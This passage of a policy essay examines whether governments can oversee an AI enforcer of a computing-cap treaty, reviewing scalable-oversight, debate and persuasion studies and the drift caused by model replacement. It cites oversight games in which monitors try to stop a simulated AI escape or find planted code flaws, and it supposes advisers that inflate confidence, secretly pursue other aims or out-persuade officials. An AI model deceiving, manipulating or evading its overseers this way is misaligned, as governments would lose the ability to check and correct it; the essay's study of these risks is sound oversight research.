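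Such gains are hardest to assess for the party that understands the details least. According to Canfil, the Soviet Union kept its novichok work secret during the negotiations because it expected the lists to have gaps, and states confident of a technological lead may prefer specific rules for similar reasons. A government that can't follow 40,000 thresholds can't easily tell whether it is gaining 19% more computing or giving its rival a loophole. It could accept tailored thresholds only for sites where any advantage to the other side would do little harm.

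The right to leave is the simplest protection, but it becomes less useful as more comes to depend on the treaty. If leaving would do a government 100 units of harm and bad terms do it 60, the government will stay, and an enforcer could let the terms get considerably worse before anyone had a reason to leave. Governments can reduce the harm of leaving by keeping a basic version of the cap that human inspectors could enforce on their own. They would have to pay for inspectors who had little to do in most years, and they would need to switch the enforcer off now and then to test whether the inspectors could manage without it.

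## Can people judge amendments they could not have worked out themselves?

Governments could keep detailed terms if officials could judge complicated drafts with AI help, even drafts they could never have written. Many people who can't solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. Researchers in scalable oversight study when people can check AI work they couldn't have done themselves. In a typical experiment, people who know little about a subject answer hard questions about it with help from a stronger AI model. The researchers already know the correct answers.

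People have to do better with an AI's help than without it, but they also have to do better than if they had accepted whatever it recommended, because otherwise their own judgement adds nothing. Measuring only accuracy can hide this second improvement. Suppose an AI recommends 24 amendments, of which 18 are good and 6 are harmful. A government that approves all of them is right 75% of the time, and so is one that catches 3 of the harmful ones but wrongly rejects 3 good ones. If each good amendment brings 1 unit of benefit and each harmful one does 2 units of harm, the first government gains 6 units overall and the second gains 9.

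### Help from one adviser

In an early study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who questioned a language model in conversation answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the gain may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. That strategy only helps while people know things that the model doesn't.

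Recchia and colleagues then tested people on subjects where few would have such knowledge. They gave 192 online participants four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. On their own, participants got 55% right, slightly better than guessing. After questioning the model they got 71%, but they would have got 75% by copying its answer every time.

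People moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, so they did not defer blindly. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of these, they had got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. But a model that is consistently wrong, or deceives people competently, would not contradict itself so readily.

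In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. Those with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. Ten other people did the research without AI help and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 assisted participants, but ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

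Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. Officials who read an adviser's recommendation before investigating a complaint could make the same mistake. If the complaint is that storm forecasts are late, the officials would probably find some evidence for almost any plausible cause the adviser named.

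Many older experiments also found that adding a person to a good AI system lowered accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. The combination tended to do well when people were better than the AI at the task, and badly when the AI was better. A government that hired an adviser for 40,000 thresholds would be in the second situation, because it would hire the adviser for being better at analysing them.

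### Evidence without a verdict

People may judge better if the adviser gives them facts but withholds its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with crowd-workers who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini language model were accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual people judged about 75.1% correctly.

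On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker's reported confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. When people judged these sentences and the AI judged the rest, accuracy on the whole set was 89.3%, higher than the AI's alone.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences, with about 70 participants for each. Without help, individuals got 69.3% right. Showing them search results and quotations from websites, without the AI fact-checker's reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3% and was the only kind of help that improved it significantly. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw only its evidence did better than unassisted people (79.3% against 71.3%), and when the verdict was wrong, they did no worse.

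When the AI was right, participants who saw its reasoning and verdict along with the evidence got about 85% right, the best result of any group. But they did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Total accuracy reached 91.3% when a larger group voted on some sentences after seeing only the evidence and the AI judged the rest.

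In the computing-cap treaty, an adviser could similarly show officials the 900 lowered thresholds, the dates of the changes and when the forecasts arrived, and withhold its recommendation until they had formed a view. The adviser would still choose what to show. Participants in the experiment could read the original web pages and search for others, but officials might have only the enforcer's records.

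The experiment's division of labour between people and AI is harder to copy for amendments. People decided the cases on which the AI reported low confidence, about 15% of the total. Jain and colleagues could check that its confidence was reliable because they had the right answers. Governments would rarely have right answers to check against, and an AI adviser working to get an amendment passed could report high confidence to keep people from examining the amendment closely.

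The evidence also stopped helping people with the difficult sentences as they gained practice. In a later round, unassisted participants got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. Showing participants the AI's full output with its confidence in that round made them less accurate than giving them no help. A government with experienced treaty staff might therefore need a different kind of advice from one with new staff, and would have to keep testing which kind worked.

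### Advisers that argue with each other

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The method relies on false claims being easier to refute than to defend. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. The judges did better still when the debaters were more persuasive. But when judges heard from only one adviser, which was assigned one of the two answers to argue for, a stronger adviser made them less accurate because they agreed with it more often.

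Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them whether specific claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, one AI adviser argued for one side, which was the right side about half the time. In others, two AI systems argued for opposite sides. Both formats had three rounds, and the judges could ask questions.

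Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser left it almost unchanged because its large effects in both directions mostly offset each other. Judges who started with a wrong answer ended up right in 75% of sessions where the adviser correctly argued against them, but those who started with a right answer stayed right in only 49% of sessions where it wrongly argued against them. Debate helped mainly by making changes from right to wrong less common, at least among judges with mainstream views. These judges made that change in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

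In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with 507 people and a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life, a proposed form of life built from mirror images of natural molecules. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Each person read one debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement.

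| Study | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | One adviser, right 75% of the time | 55% (both groups together) | 69% |
| Same study | Arguments for both answers, then the same adviser | 55% (both groups together) | 73% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser, right about half the time | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Same study | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
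| Carro and colleagues | One adviser, right half the time | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Same study | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The gains from debate look smaller given where people started and what debate was compared with. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy was well below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, before they read a debate and only a little above it afterward. In both debate studies, the single adviser argued for an assigned side, so anyone who always believed it would be right only half the time. A real adviser would normally recommend the option it considers best. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method had helped people judge better than a modern model's freely chosen recommendation.

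Their first study came close to such a comparison. In the analysis planned in advance, participants who had read arguments for both answers did no better overall than those who only questioned the adviser. However, they did better on the questions where the adviser was wrong. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a single exchange of opposing arguments, but no over-reliance either. Debate seems to protect people somewhat from a bad adviser, but it adds little or nothing when the adviser is good.

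A government could use debate by having a second AI system argue against every amendment the adviser recommends. The experiments were easier in one respect, because one of the two debaters was always right. Two drafts of a weather exemption might both be worse than the current agreement, and two systems arguing over which draft is better would have no reason to mention it. The second system should therefore argue for rejecting the amendment instead of defending a rival draft.

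Asking several people also helped. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of small groups by vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, since participants were right 63% of the time before talking to each other and 62% afterwards. Across the debate and discussion groups, people who said they were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Ministers could apply these results by voting privately before they meet and delaying an amendment that few of them feel sure about.

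### A wider gap in ability

An adviser could eventually be much further ahead of officials than these models were of their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap widens, with AI models on both sides. They used Elo scores, the rating system from chess, in which a player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(opponent's score − own score)/400</sup>).

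A player 400 points behind its opponent therefore wins about 9% of the time.

The models played four games, each with an overseer and an opponent. In one, the overseer judged a debate. In the others, it tried to identify a hidden killer among the players, find a flaw the opponent had planted in a computer program, or stop a simulated AI system from escaping its developer. For each game, Engels and colleagues estimated how skill at overseeing and skill at evading oversight depend on a model's general ability. Their estimates allow for a minimum ability below which a model can't play at all, and a level beyond which extra ability no longer helps.

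From these relationships they estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points higher in general ability.

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding the planted flaw | 10.0% |
| Preventing the escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the rest, but a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin. The estimates also assume the best available use of intermediate steps, where a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each work 90% of the time works 73% of the time. The estimates fall further when the opponent is stronger.

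Engels and colleagues found that in debate, more capable judges decided more accurately, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. This is encouraging for AI judges because developers can improve them. Human judges don't improve with each new model, so at best their accuracy would stay the same as the advisers get stronger. All the overseers and opponents were AI models playing assigned roles, so the percentages can't be used to predict how officials would perform.

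Small risks also add up over repeated decisions, as Engels and colleagues point out. If each amendment has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious harm that officials miss, there is a 33% chance that at least one of forty amendments contains such a harm. The chance rises to about 50% after 69 amendments, which takes less than nine years at eight a year.

### Following advice without needing it

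People sometimes follow AI advice that they could easily see is wrong. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies in which 1,445 crowd-workers classified simple images. The workers could do the task perfectly on their own, so lack of knowledge can't explain why a substantial share of them followed the AI's wrong recommendations. Part of the reason was that they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with the AI.

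Participants conformed less when they thought their decisions had serious real-life consequences. Ministers who vote on limits on dangerous AI training might therefore be more independent than people who label pictures for a small fee. But an official adviser appointed by treaty would have a standing that no labelling tool has, and a junior official might find it awkward to object to its drafts.

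Good advice can also do harm later. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players, 36 of them with master titles, play full games. In some games, an AI system showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical. In the rest, they had no help.

Seeing the best move improved the move players made, but on the following moves they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. They had to play on from a position they hadn't chosen, without having done the thinking that led to it. A warning without a recommended move improved the immediate move less, but it also improved the moves after it. Both kinds of help produced better results than no help. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the warning alone, while weaker players gained less from it.

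Amending a treaty is similar in that each decision affects the next. A government that approves a new formula for detecting AI training must then notice its side effects and judge the next proposal to change it. An adviser that only reported that thresholds for weather sites had been drifting downwards might prepare officials better for this than one that also drafted the amendment. But officials who resemble the weaker chess players would probably need the draft as well. The chess players who received recommendations also did better overall.

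Human approval can also make other people more willing to accept AI advice, whether or not it improves the advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large German savings bank. An AI model produced investment advice, which human bankers could change before it went to customers. The bankers' changes did not lower the advice's average quality. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had the final say than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments.

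The evidence suggests that customers felt more emotional trust, not that they expected better advice. In this case they benefited because the advice was worth following. A parliament that ratifies an amendment because a minister has approved it could be reacting the same way. If the minister understood the draft no better than the members did, the members' extra confidence would have no basis.

### An adviser that argues for its draft

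Even if people can recognise a good answer, an adviser might also try to win them over. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, talked by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

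Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, ordinary people raised agreement with a position by 4.7 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament raised it by 7.2. After about eight hours of paid preparation and an hour and a half of live practice, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Most of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and did slightly better, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. Across the first two experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

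AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply quickly. In the first experiment, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did only as well as the coached debaters. A treaty could impose a similar limit by allowing the adviser two pages to recommend an amendment and giving critics the same space. The limit might remove facts officials need, so the full evidence should stay available on request.

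These results don't show that people made worse decisions. The policy questions had no agreed right answer, and someone who changes her mind after learning relevant facts may be judging well. The conversations were also short, and participants had no staff to check the AI's claims, as a ministry would. But knowing more about the issue offered only modest protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The effect also extended beyond opinions. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

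Data from everyday use gives some idea of how often people hand over their judgement without anyone trying to persuade them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for those with the potential to disempower the user. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote personal messages that the user apparently sent unchanged. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but the rate was higher in personal matters such as relationships.

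This rate is low and measures potential rather than actual harm. But it rose over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. Governments should therefore be careful about choosing an adviser based on how satisfied officials are with it, because an adviser that spares officials difficult decisions could score very well.

### When a second adviser makes the same mistake

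If two advisers each miss 10% of the loopholes in draft amendments, the number that both miss depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

| Share of the first adviser's misses that the second also misses | Loopholes both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent mistakes) | 10 |
| 30% | 30 |
| 60% | 60 |
| 100% | 100 |

In the last row, the second adviser is useless as a check, even though it finds 90% of loopholes when tested alone. A government that compared advisers only by their individual accuracy would not notice this.

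Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges, which come closest to several advisers consulting each other. The researchers instructed some judges in each panel to hold a true belief about the topic and the others a false one. The judges read a debate and then discussed it. In panels of seven copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 50.9% before the discussion to 48.1% after it, a change small enough to be due to chance. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

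The difference shows up in how judges in the minority behaved. In the panels of copies, those who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion among copies did more to spread mistakes than to correct them. Using different models may not account for the whole effect, however, because the researchers also gave members of the mixed panels different personal backgrounds to imitate. Enlarging the panels from three to seven judges made no significant difference.

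Two copies of one model can still help people judge a draft amendment if one attacks it and the other defends it. In the debates that helped human judges, both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5. A copy that has to attack a draft may find a flaw it would have overlooked while defending it, but it can't raise an objection that the model can't identify in either role.

Governments could plant loopholes in old drafts to measure how often two advisers miss the same ones. If each adviser missed 20 of 200 loopholes and their mistakes were independent, they would have about 2 misses in common. If they had 12 in common, the second adviser would have missed 60% of what the first one missed. The test would cover only loopholes that people had already thought of, and it would not detect a shared bias. Two advisers with unrelated blind spots can still be biased in the same direction, in which case Krishna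 and Morgan's model implies that the second adds nothing.

### A direct test of amendment

Almost every question in the experiments on accuracy had a definite answer that somebody already knew, such as whether a Lojban sentence was correct. An amendment also involves choices about values, such as how long a storm warning may be delayed to prevent some hidden computing. Its effects may take years to appear, and some will depend on how the other state reacts.

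Most participants were crowd-workers who spent a few minutes on each question, whereas officials amending a treaty would have 90 days and could hire specialists. This should make the officials better judges. But they would also face party loyalty, lobbying and fatigue, and they could not expect a researcher to tell them afterwards whether they had been right.

Researchers can study amendment even when people disagree about values. Lupia defines a choice as competent if the person would make it again with more information, and researchers can test this by experiment without deciding which values are correct.

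Each team of civil servants would represent a country in a simulation of the computing-cap treaty. Before seeing any draft, each team would write down what it wanted and how much delay, cost and cheating it would accept. It would then vote on 24 amendments, chosen by the researchers so that about 18 served the team's stated aims and 6 damaged them. The simulation would calculate each amendment's effects over the next two simulated years, with some of the damage appearing only in the second year.

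Different groups of teams would receive different help:

| Group | What the teams receive |
|---|---|
| No adviser | the draft and the treaty's records |
| Evidence | the same, plus facts selected by an AI adviser |
| Recommendation | the evidence, plus the adviser's reasoning and verdict |
| Opposition | all of this, plus a second AI system that argues for rejection |

The last group resembles a format in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), in which the judge sees one proposed answer and a critic's argument about it. The paper uses debate mainly to produce feedback for training AI models, not to help people decide. In half the teams with an adviser, the adviser would secretly favour more monitoring than the team wanted.

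The study would mainly measure how many harmful amendments each group caught and how many good ones it rejected, compared with approving everything the adviser recommended. Researchers would need roughly 150 independent votes on harmful amendments in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a 60% catch rate from a 75% one. If each team cast six such votes, each group would need at least 25 teams, and probably more because votes by the same team are not fully independent.

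After the last vote, the teams would see everything the amendments had done and vote again. The share of votes they left unchanged would measure competence in Lupia's sense. If many teams decided that their original aims had been wrong, researchers could check whether their aims had shifted towards what the adviser favoured. Finally, the researchers would remove the adviser, introduce a new fault and ask each team to write its own amendment. If teams that had received recommendations did worse than teams that had received only evidence, the delayed harm found in chess would also apply to treaties.

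Such an experiment would be expensive, but much less so than learning the answer from a real treaty. Its main weakness is that the researchers would have written the simulated world, so they could not find out whether officials would notice a kind of harm they had not thought to include.

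## Can the terms change through interpretation, without any amendment?

When an AI system decides what a treaty's words mean, its supplier can change the agreement by replacing the model, without changing the text or the amendment procedure. Even officials who judged every draft amendment perfectly would not prevent this, because they control only the changes that reach a vote.

Suppose the computing-cap treaty exempts "public weather forecasting", and the enforcer has 100 borderline cases on file. One involves a private firm that sells storm warnings to ports, and another involves a university that trains a forecasting model on old storms. The enforcer's current model permits 40 of them. The supplier then replaces it with one that permits 55. Nobody has proposed an amendment, so neither government gets notice of the change or a chance to veto it.

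The totals can hide most of the changes in individual decisions. If the successor permits the same 40 sites and 15 more, 15 decisions change. If it permits only 30 of the original 40 and 25 of the other 60, 35 change. At the extreme, it could refuse all 40 and permit 55 of the rest, changing 95 of the 100 decisions. A government that watched only the approval rate would see the same 15-point rise in all three cases, and it would see no change if the successor permitted a different 40 sites.

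Human interpreters change too, and electing new judges is not considered an amendment. But a model update replaces the whole interpreter at once, while the International Court of Justice normally fills only five of its fifteen seats every three years, so most of the judges who decided the last case are still there for the next one.

### How a treaty-following agent would interpret a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, is the most detailed plan for AI interpretation of treaties. Each state's AI agents would have to refuse any action that breached the treaty, and they would use the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation to decide whether an action did. Those rules start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The agents would also have to consider the parties' later agreements and practice, and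 any other relevant rules of international law. If the meaning was still unclear or absurd, they could consult the negotiating records.

The article argues that AI systems could interpret treaties, because the Convention doesn't specify who may do so. But it claims little legal authority for them, since an agent's interpretation would guide only its own behaviour and would not bind anyone else. This limit may matter little in practice, because if the agent that runs a data centre refuses a job, the job doesn't run, whatever the refusal's legal standing.

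The article concedes that negotiating records are often scattered or closed to the public, and that governments could plant false evidence of how the parties have applied a treaty. A pro-Russian network called Pravda has published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models, and in later tests leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. Agents could guard against planted evidence by relying only on authenticated records.

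It is harder to prevent agents from favouring their own side. According to the article, states will probably want agents that give some weight to national interests where the text allows several defensible interpretations. One state's agents might then permit 55 of the borderline cases while its rival's still permit 40. The article suggests that states may tolerate small differences in interpretation, but rivals that have agreed to cap computing sites would probably not consider 15 extra sites a small difference.

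States could reduce the problem by defining key terms in the treaty or by writing their own rules of interpretation. One such rule would require agents to follow the practice of other treaty-following agents, so that their interpretations converge. Each agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, leaving a very large record to follow. But agents can also converge on a mistake. If the successor's 55 permits count as practice, they become evidence of the treaty's meaning for the model that replaces it. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, the parties' practice by default establishes an agreement on meaning only if they know of it and accept it. A treaty that let agents' decisions count automatically would remove that protection.

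The article also proposes a tribunal of human judges, modeled on the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. It would rule on incidents and, in advance, on hypothetical cases, and agents would follow its rulings or predict what it would decide. If such a tribunal ruled on the 100 weather cases, every later model would have authoritative answers to them. The article accepts that a tribunal might also drift from what the parties want, and that states might leave the treaty as a result.

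The article leaves open how to keep agents faithful to a treaty from one generation of models to the next. One suggestion is to lock certified models against any change. The article also describes current agents as too brittle to run a treaty directly.

### How much AI interpretations vary

US courts often ask how an ordinary speaker of English would understand a disputed word. One federal judge, Kevin Newsom, put that question to chatbots in a case about whether installing a trampoline counted as "landscaping". *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots' answers to such questions are stable. The study gave 15 models 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts and asked in nine wordings whether the policy covered the loss. Some wordings changed the order of the choices, for example, and others asked whether the loss was *not* covered.

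Across nine wordings of the question, the model gave both answers at least once in all but 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. One wording contained a double negative that is hard for people too. The models also varied widely in consistency. GPT-4, the most consistent, gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. At best, Purushothama and colleagues could use GPT-4 to predict the majority human view correctly 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

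The most useful results on model replacement compare versions of a model before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The versions received the same scenarios in the same wording.

| Model | Scenarios judged "covered" before tuning (of 138) | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 127 | 53 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 80 | 0 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 28 | 59 |
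| Gemma, 7 billion | 39 | 131 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 70 | 53 |

For 84 of the scenarios, a majority of people judged that the scenario was covered. Further training moved some models' totals closer to 84 and others further away, so a government could not have assumed that a newer version would be closer to ordinary usage.

Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basics, which nobody would use to run a treaty. Instruction tuning also changes a model more than a routine update does. Their scoring relied on the probability of the model's first word, and *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which did not study legal questions, found that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from such crude scoring. But Purushothama and colleagues compared their measure with verdicts taken from the models' written answers and found their measure more reliable.

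Other studies found instability in stronger models. For *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Jonathan Choi tested 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and reported that the answers depended heavily on the phrasing, the model and how he processed the output. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave leading models of the time 500 questions from real cases, with the randomness setting at zero. The models sometimes named a different winner when asked the identical question again. A government comparing two versions of an enforcer should therefore run the old version twice first. If the two runs differ on 10 of the 100 cases, about 10 of the differences between the old and new versions may be noise.

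Models from different suppliers can also give different answers about what a contract requires of people. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus collected 158,388 decisions from five leading systems on whether a party should break a contract and pay damages when that was cheaper than performing it. On identical cases, the systems' rates of recommending breach differed by up to 96 percentage points. The question is partly one of values, and lawyers also disagree about it, but two governments that switched suppliers could get a different answer.

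### When the models agree

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and 26 AI models graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Humans and models largely agreed where the grading rules settled the matter. On points the rules didn't cover, two examiners adopted one reasonable reading and the third adopted another. Of the 26 models, 22 matched or came close to the majority's reading, and only one came close to the third examiner's.

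Swapping one of these models for another would usually have changed little, which is reassuring, but such consistency can also hide ambiguity. Suppose the two governments signed the weather exemption with different ideas of what "public" meant. Every available model might choose the same meaning, and the government that lost would have no sign that the text had been ambiguous. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) similarly points out that Newsom's experiment assumed "landscaping" had one correct meaning. Since models tend to share mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence of what the parties agreed to.

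AI systems may also be stable in a way that human judges are not. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, and none of the changes they tried in its instructions made it behave more like the judges.

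*Silicon Formalism* (2026) compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a claim by a passenger injured in a traffic accident. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, unlike the judges.

Governments might well prefer an enforcer like this because it would be predictable. But Posner and Saran see the judges' inconsistency as partly a strength, because human judges can depart from rules that "would produce bad outcomes from a moral, social, or policy standpoint" (quoted in Norton and Rapoport 2025). If the parties to an existing treaty have relied on that flexibility, giving the treaty to a strict AI enforcer would change its effect on the first day, before anyone replaced a model.

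### Predicting what the parties would have written

None of these experiments could check an answer against what the parties to an agreement meant. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that AI interpretation has this problem generally. Even if a method gave consistent answers, its supporters would still have to show that it measures legal meaning, and they have not done so.

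In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) found a partial way round this. They took real, signed contracts and hid a negotiated term, usually one about what happens if a certain event occurs. They described such an event and asked readers to predict the hidden term. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. AI models were right 88% of the time, and different models given different instructions consistently gave the same answer. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts.

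When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote a contract to favour the other side, the models' predictions shifted accordingly, which shows that the models were using the contracts and not just guessing at normal practice. This is the best evidence so far that AI could fill a gap in an agreement as the parties would have wanted, and it makes the older models' poor results look less worrying.

The models' success carries over to a computing treaty only in part. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of it came from general expectations about how deals of that kind work. Models can learn those expectations from the many existing sales contracts, but there are no AI-enforced treaties to learn from. The models were nearly perfect on commercially normal terms but right only about 60% of the time on unusual ones, though still ahead of every human group. At that rate, an enforcer filling 100 gaps in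 an unusual treaty would get about 40 wrong, and its mistakes might tend toward the usual terms. A state that had bargained hard for an odd exception could find the enforcer filling the gaps around it with the very terms the state had negotiated to avoid.

The experiment also depends on how people write contracts. Lawyers reuse old templates and protect a deal in several clauses, so the remaining text contains clues to a missing term. A treaty drafted by an AI system might not contain the same clues, or the clues might reflect the drafting model's habits more than any bargain between governments. An enforcer built on the same model could then recover the missing term easily, but this would show only that the two systems have similar habits.

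Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties add "Choice of Model" clauses to their contracts. In the computing-cap treaty, such a clause could name the version that permits 40 cases and forbid the supplier to replace it without both governments' consent. It would also limit the supplier's influence, which matters because private interests shape these models, as Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*. But a frozen model would become increasingly outdated on new chips and training methods, and nobody could repair its security flaws.

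The governments could instead allow a successor once it had matched the old version's decisions on a set of test cases. The supplier must not see the cases in advance, or it could train the successor to pass. Even if the successor matched the old version on 100 randomly chosen cases, it could still disagree on up to about 3% of all cases, at a 95% confidence level. If the enforcer had to interpret the exemption for 10,000 jobs a year, it could decide up to about 300 of them differently.

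### When the parties overrule the interpreter

The parties can also correct an interpreter by issuing an authoritative interpretation. Interpreters must take such a statement into account, but lawyers disagree about how much weight it carries. Some hold that it settles the matter because the parties made the treaty. Others treat it as one factor among several, which a tribunal may give less weight if it contradicts the text. Without that limit, governments could avoid a parliamentary vote on an amendment by calling it an interpretation. The Commission's conclusions are compatible with both views, because under them an agreement on meaning may be legally binding but need not be.

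A dispute under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between Canada, Mexico and the United States raised this question. NAFTA let foreign investors bring claims against the three governments before arbitrators, and promised investors "fair and equitable treatment". In April 2001, the tribunal in *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* decided that this phrase promised more than the minimum standard in customary international law. On 31 July, the three countries' trade ministers issued a joint note rejecting that interpretation. Article 1131(2) of NAFTA made such notes binding on tribunals.

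The *Pope & Talbot* tribunal still had to set damages. In May 2002 it remarked that it would call the note an amendment if it had to choose, but it didn't have to, because it found that Canada had broken the promise even as the ministers understood it. Later tribunals generally accepted the note. In *ADF v. United States* (2003), the arbitrators reasoned that nobody could speak about the parties' intentions with more authority than the parties.

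The ministers had established that they had the final say on what the treaty meant, but their note referred tribunals to the minimum standard in customary law, which also needs interpreting. In 2009 the tribunal in *Glamis Gold v. United States* held that only egregious conduct would violate that standard. A year later, the tribunal in *Merrill & Ring v. Canada* interpreted it so broadly that the note made little difference.

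The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives its members a similar power. Under Article IX:2 of its founding agreement, only the members may adopt formal interpretations. Adoption requires a three-quarters majority, which is 125 of the 166 members, and they may not use this power to bypass the amendment procedure. The public record contains no interpretation adopted this way.

*Treaty-Following AI* cites the WTO's dispute panels and Appellate Body as interpreters that gained a much larger role than the founders had planned, although the members had formally kept a role in interpretation for themselves. The United States accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers. The members could not agree to correct it, but the United States alone was able to block new appointments, and by December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear new appeals.

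### Correcting an interpreter that works faster than governments

NAFTA's ministers took about 16 weeks to respond, which is fast for three governments, and tribunals decided few cases in that time. If the computing-cap enforcer handled 100 new borderline cases a week, it would decide 1,600 in the same period. A successor that permitted 55% of them instead of 40% would allow about 240 extra jobs. A later statement could block further jobs, but it would not undo training runs that had already finished.

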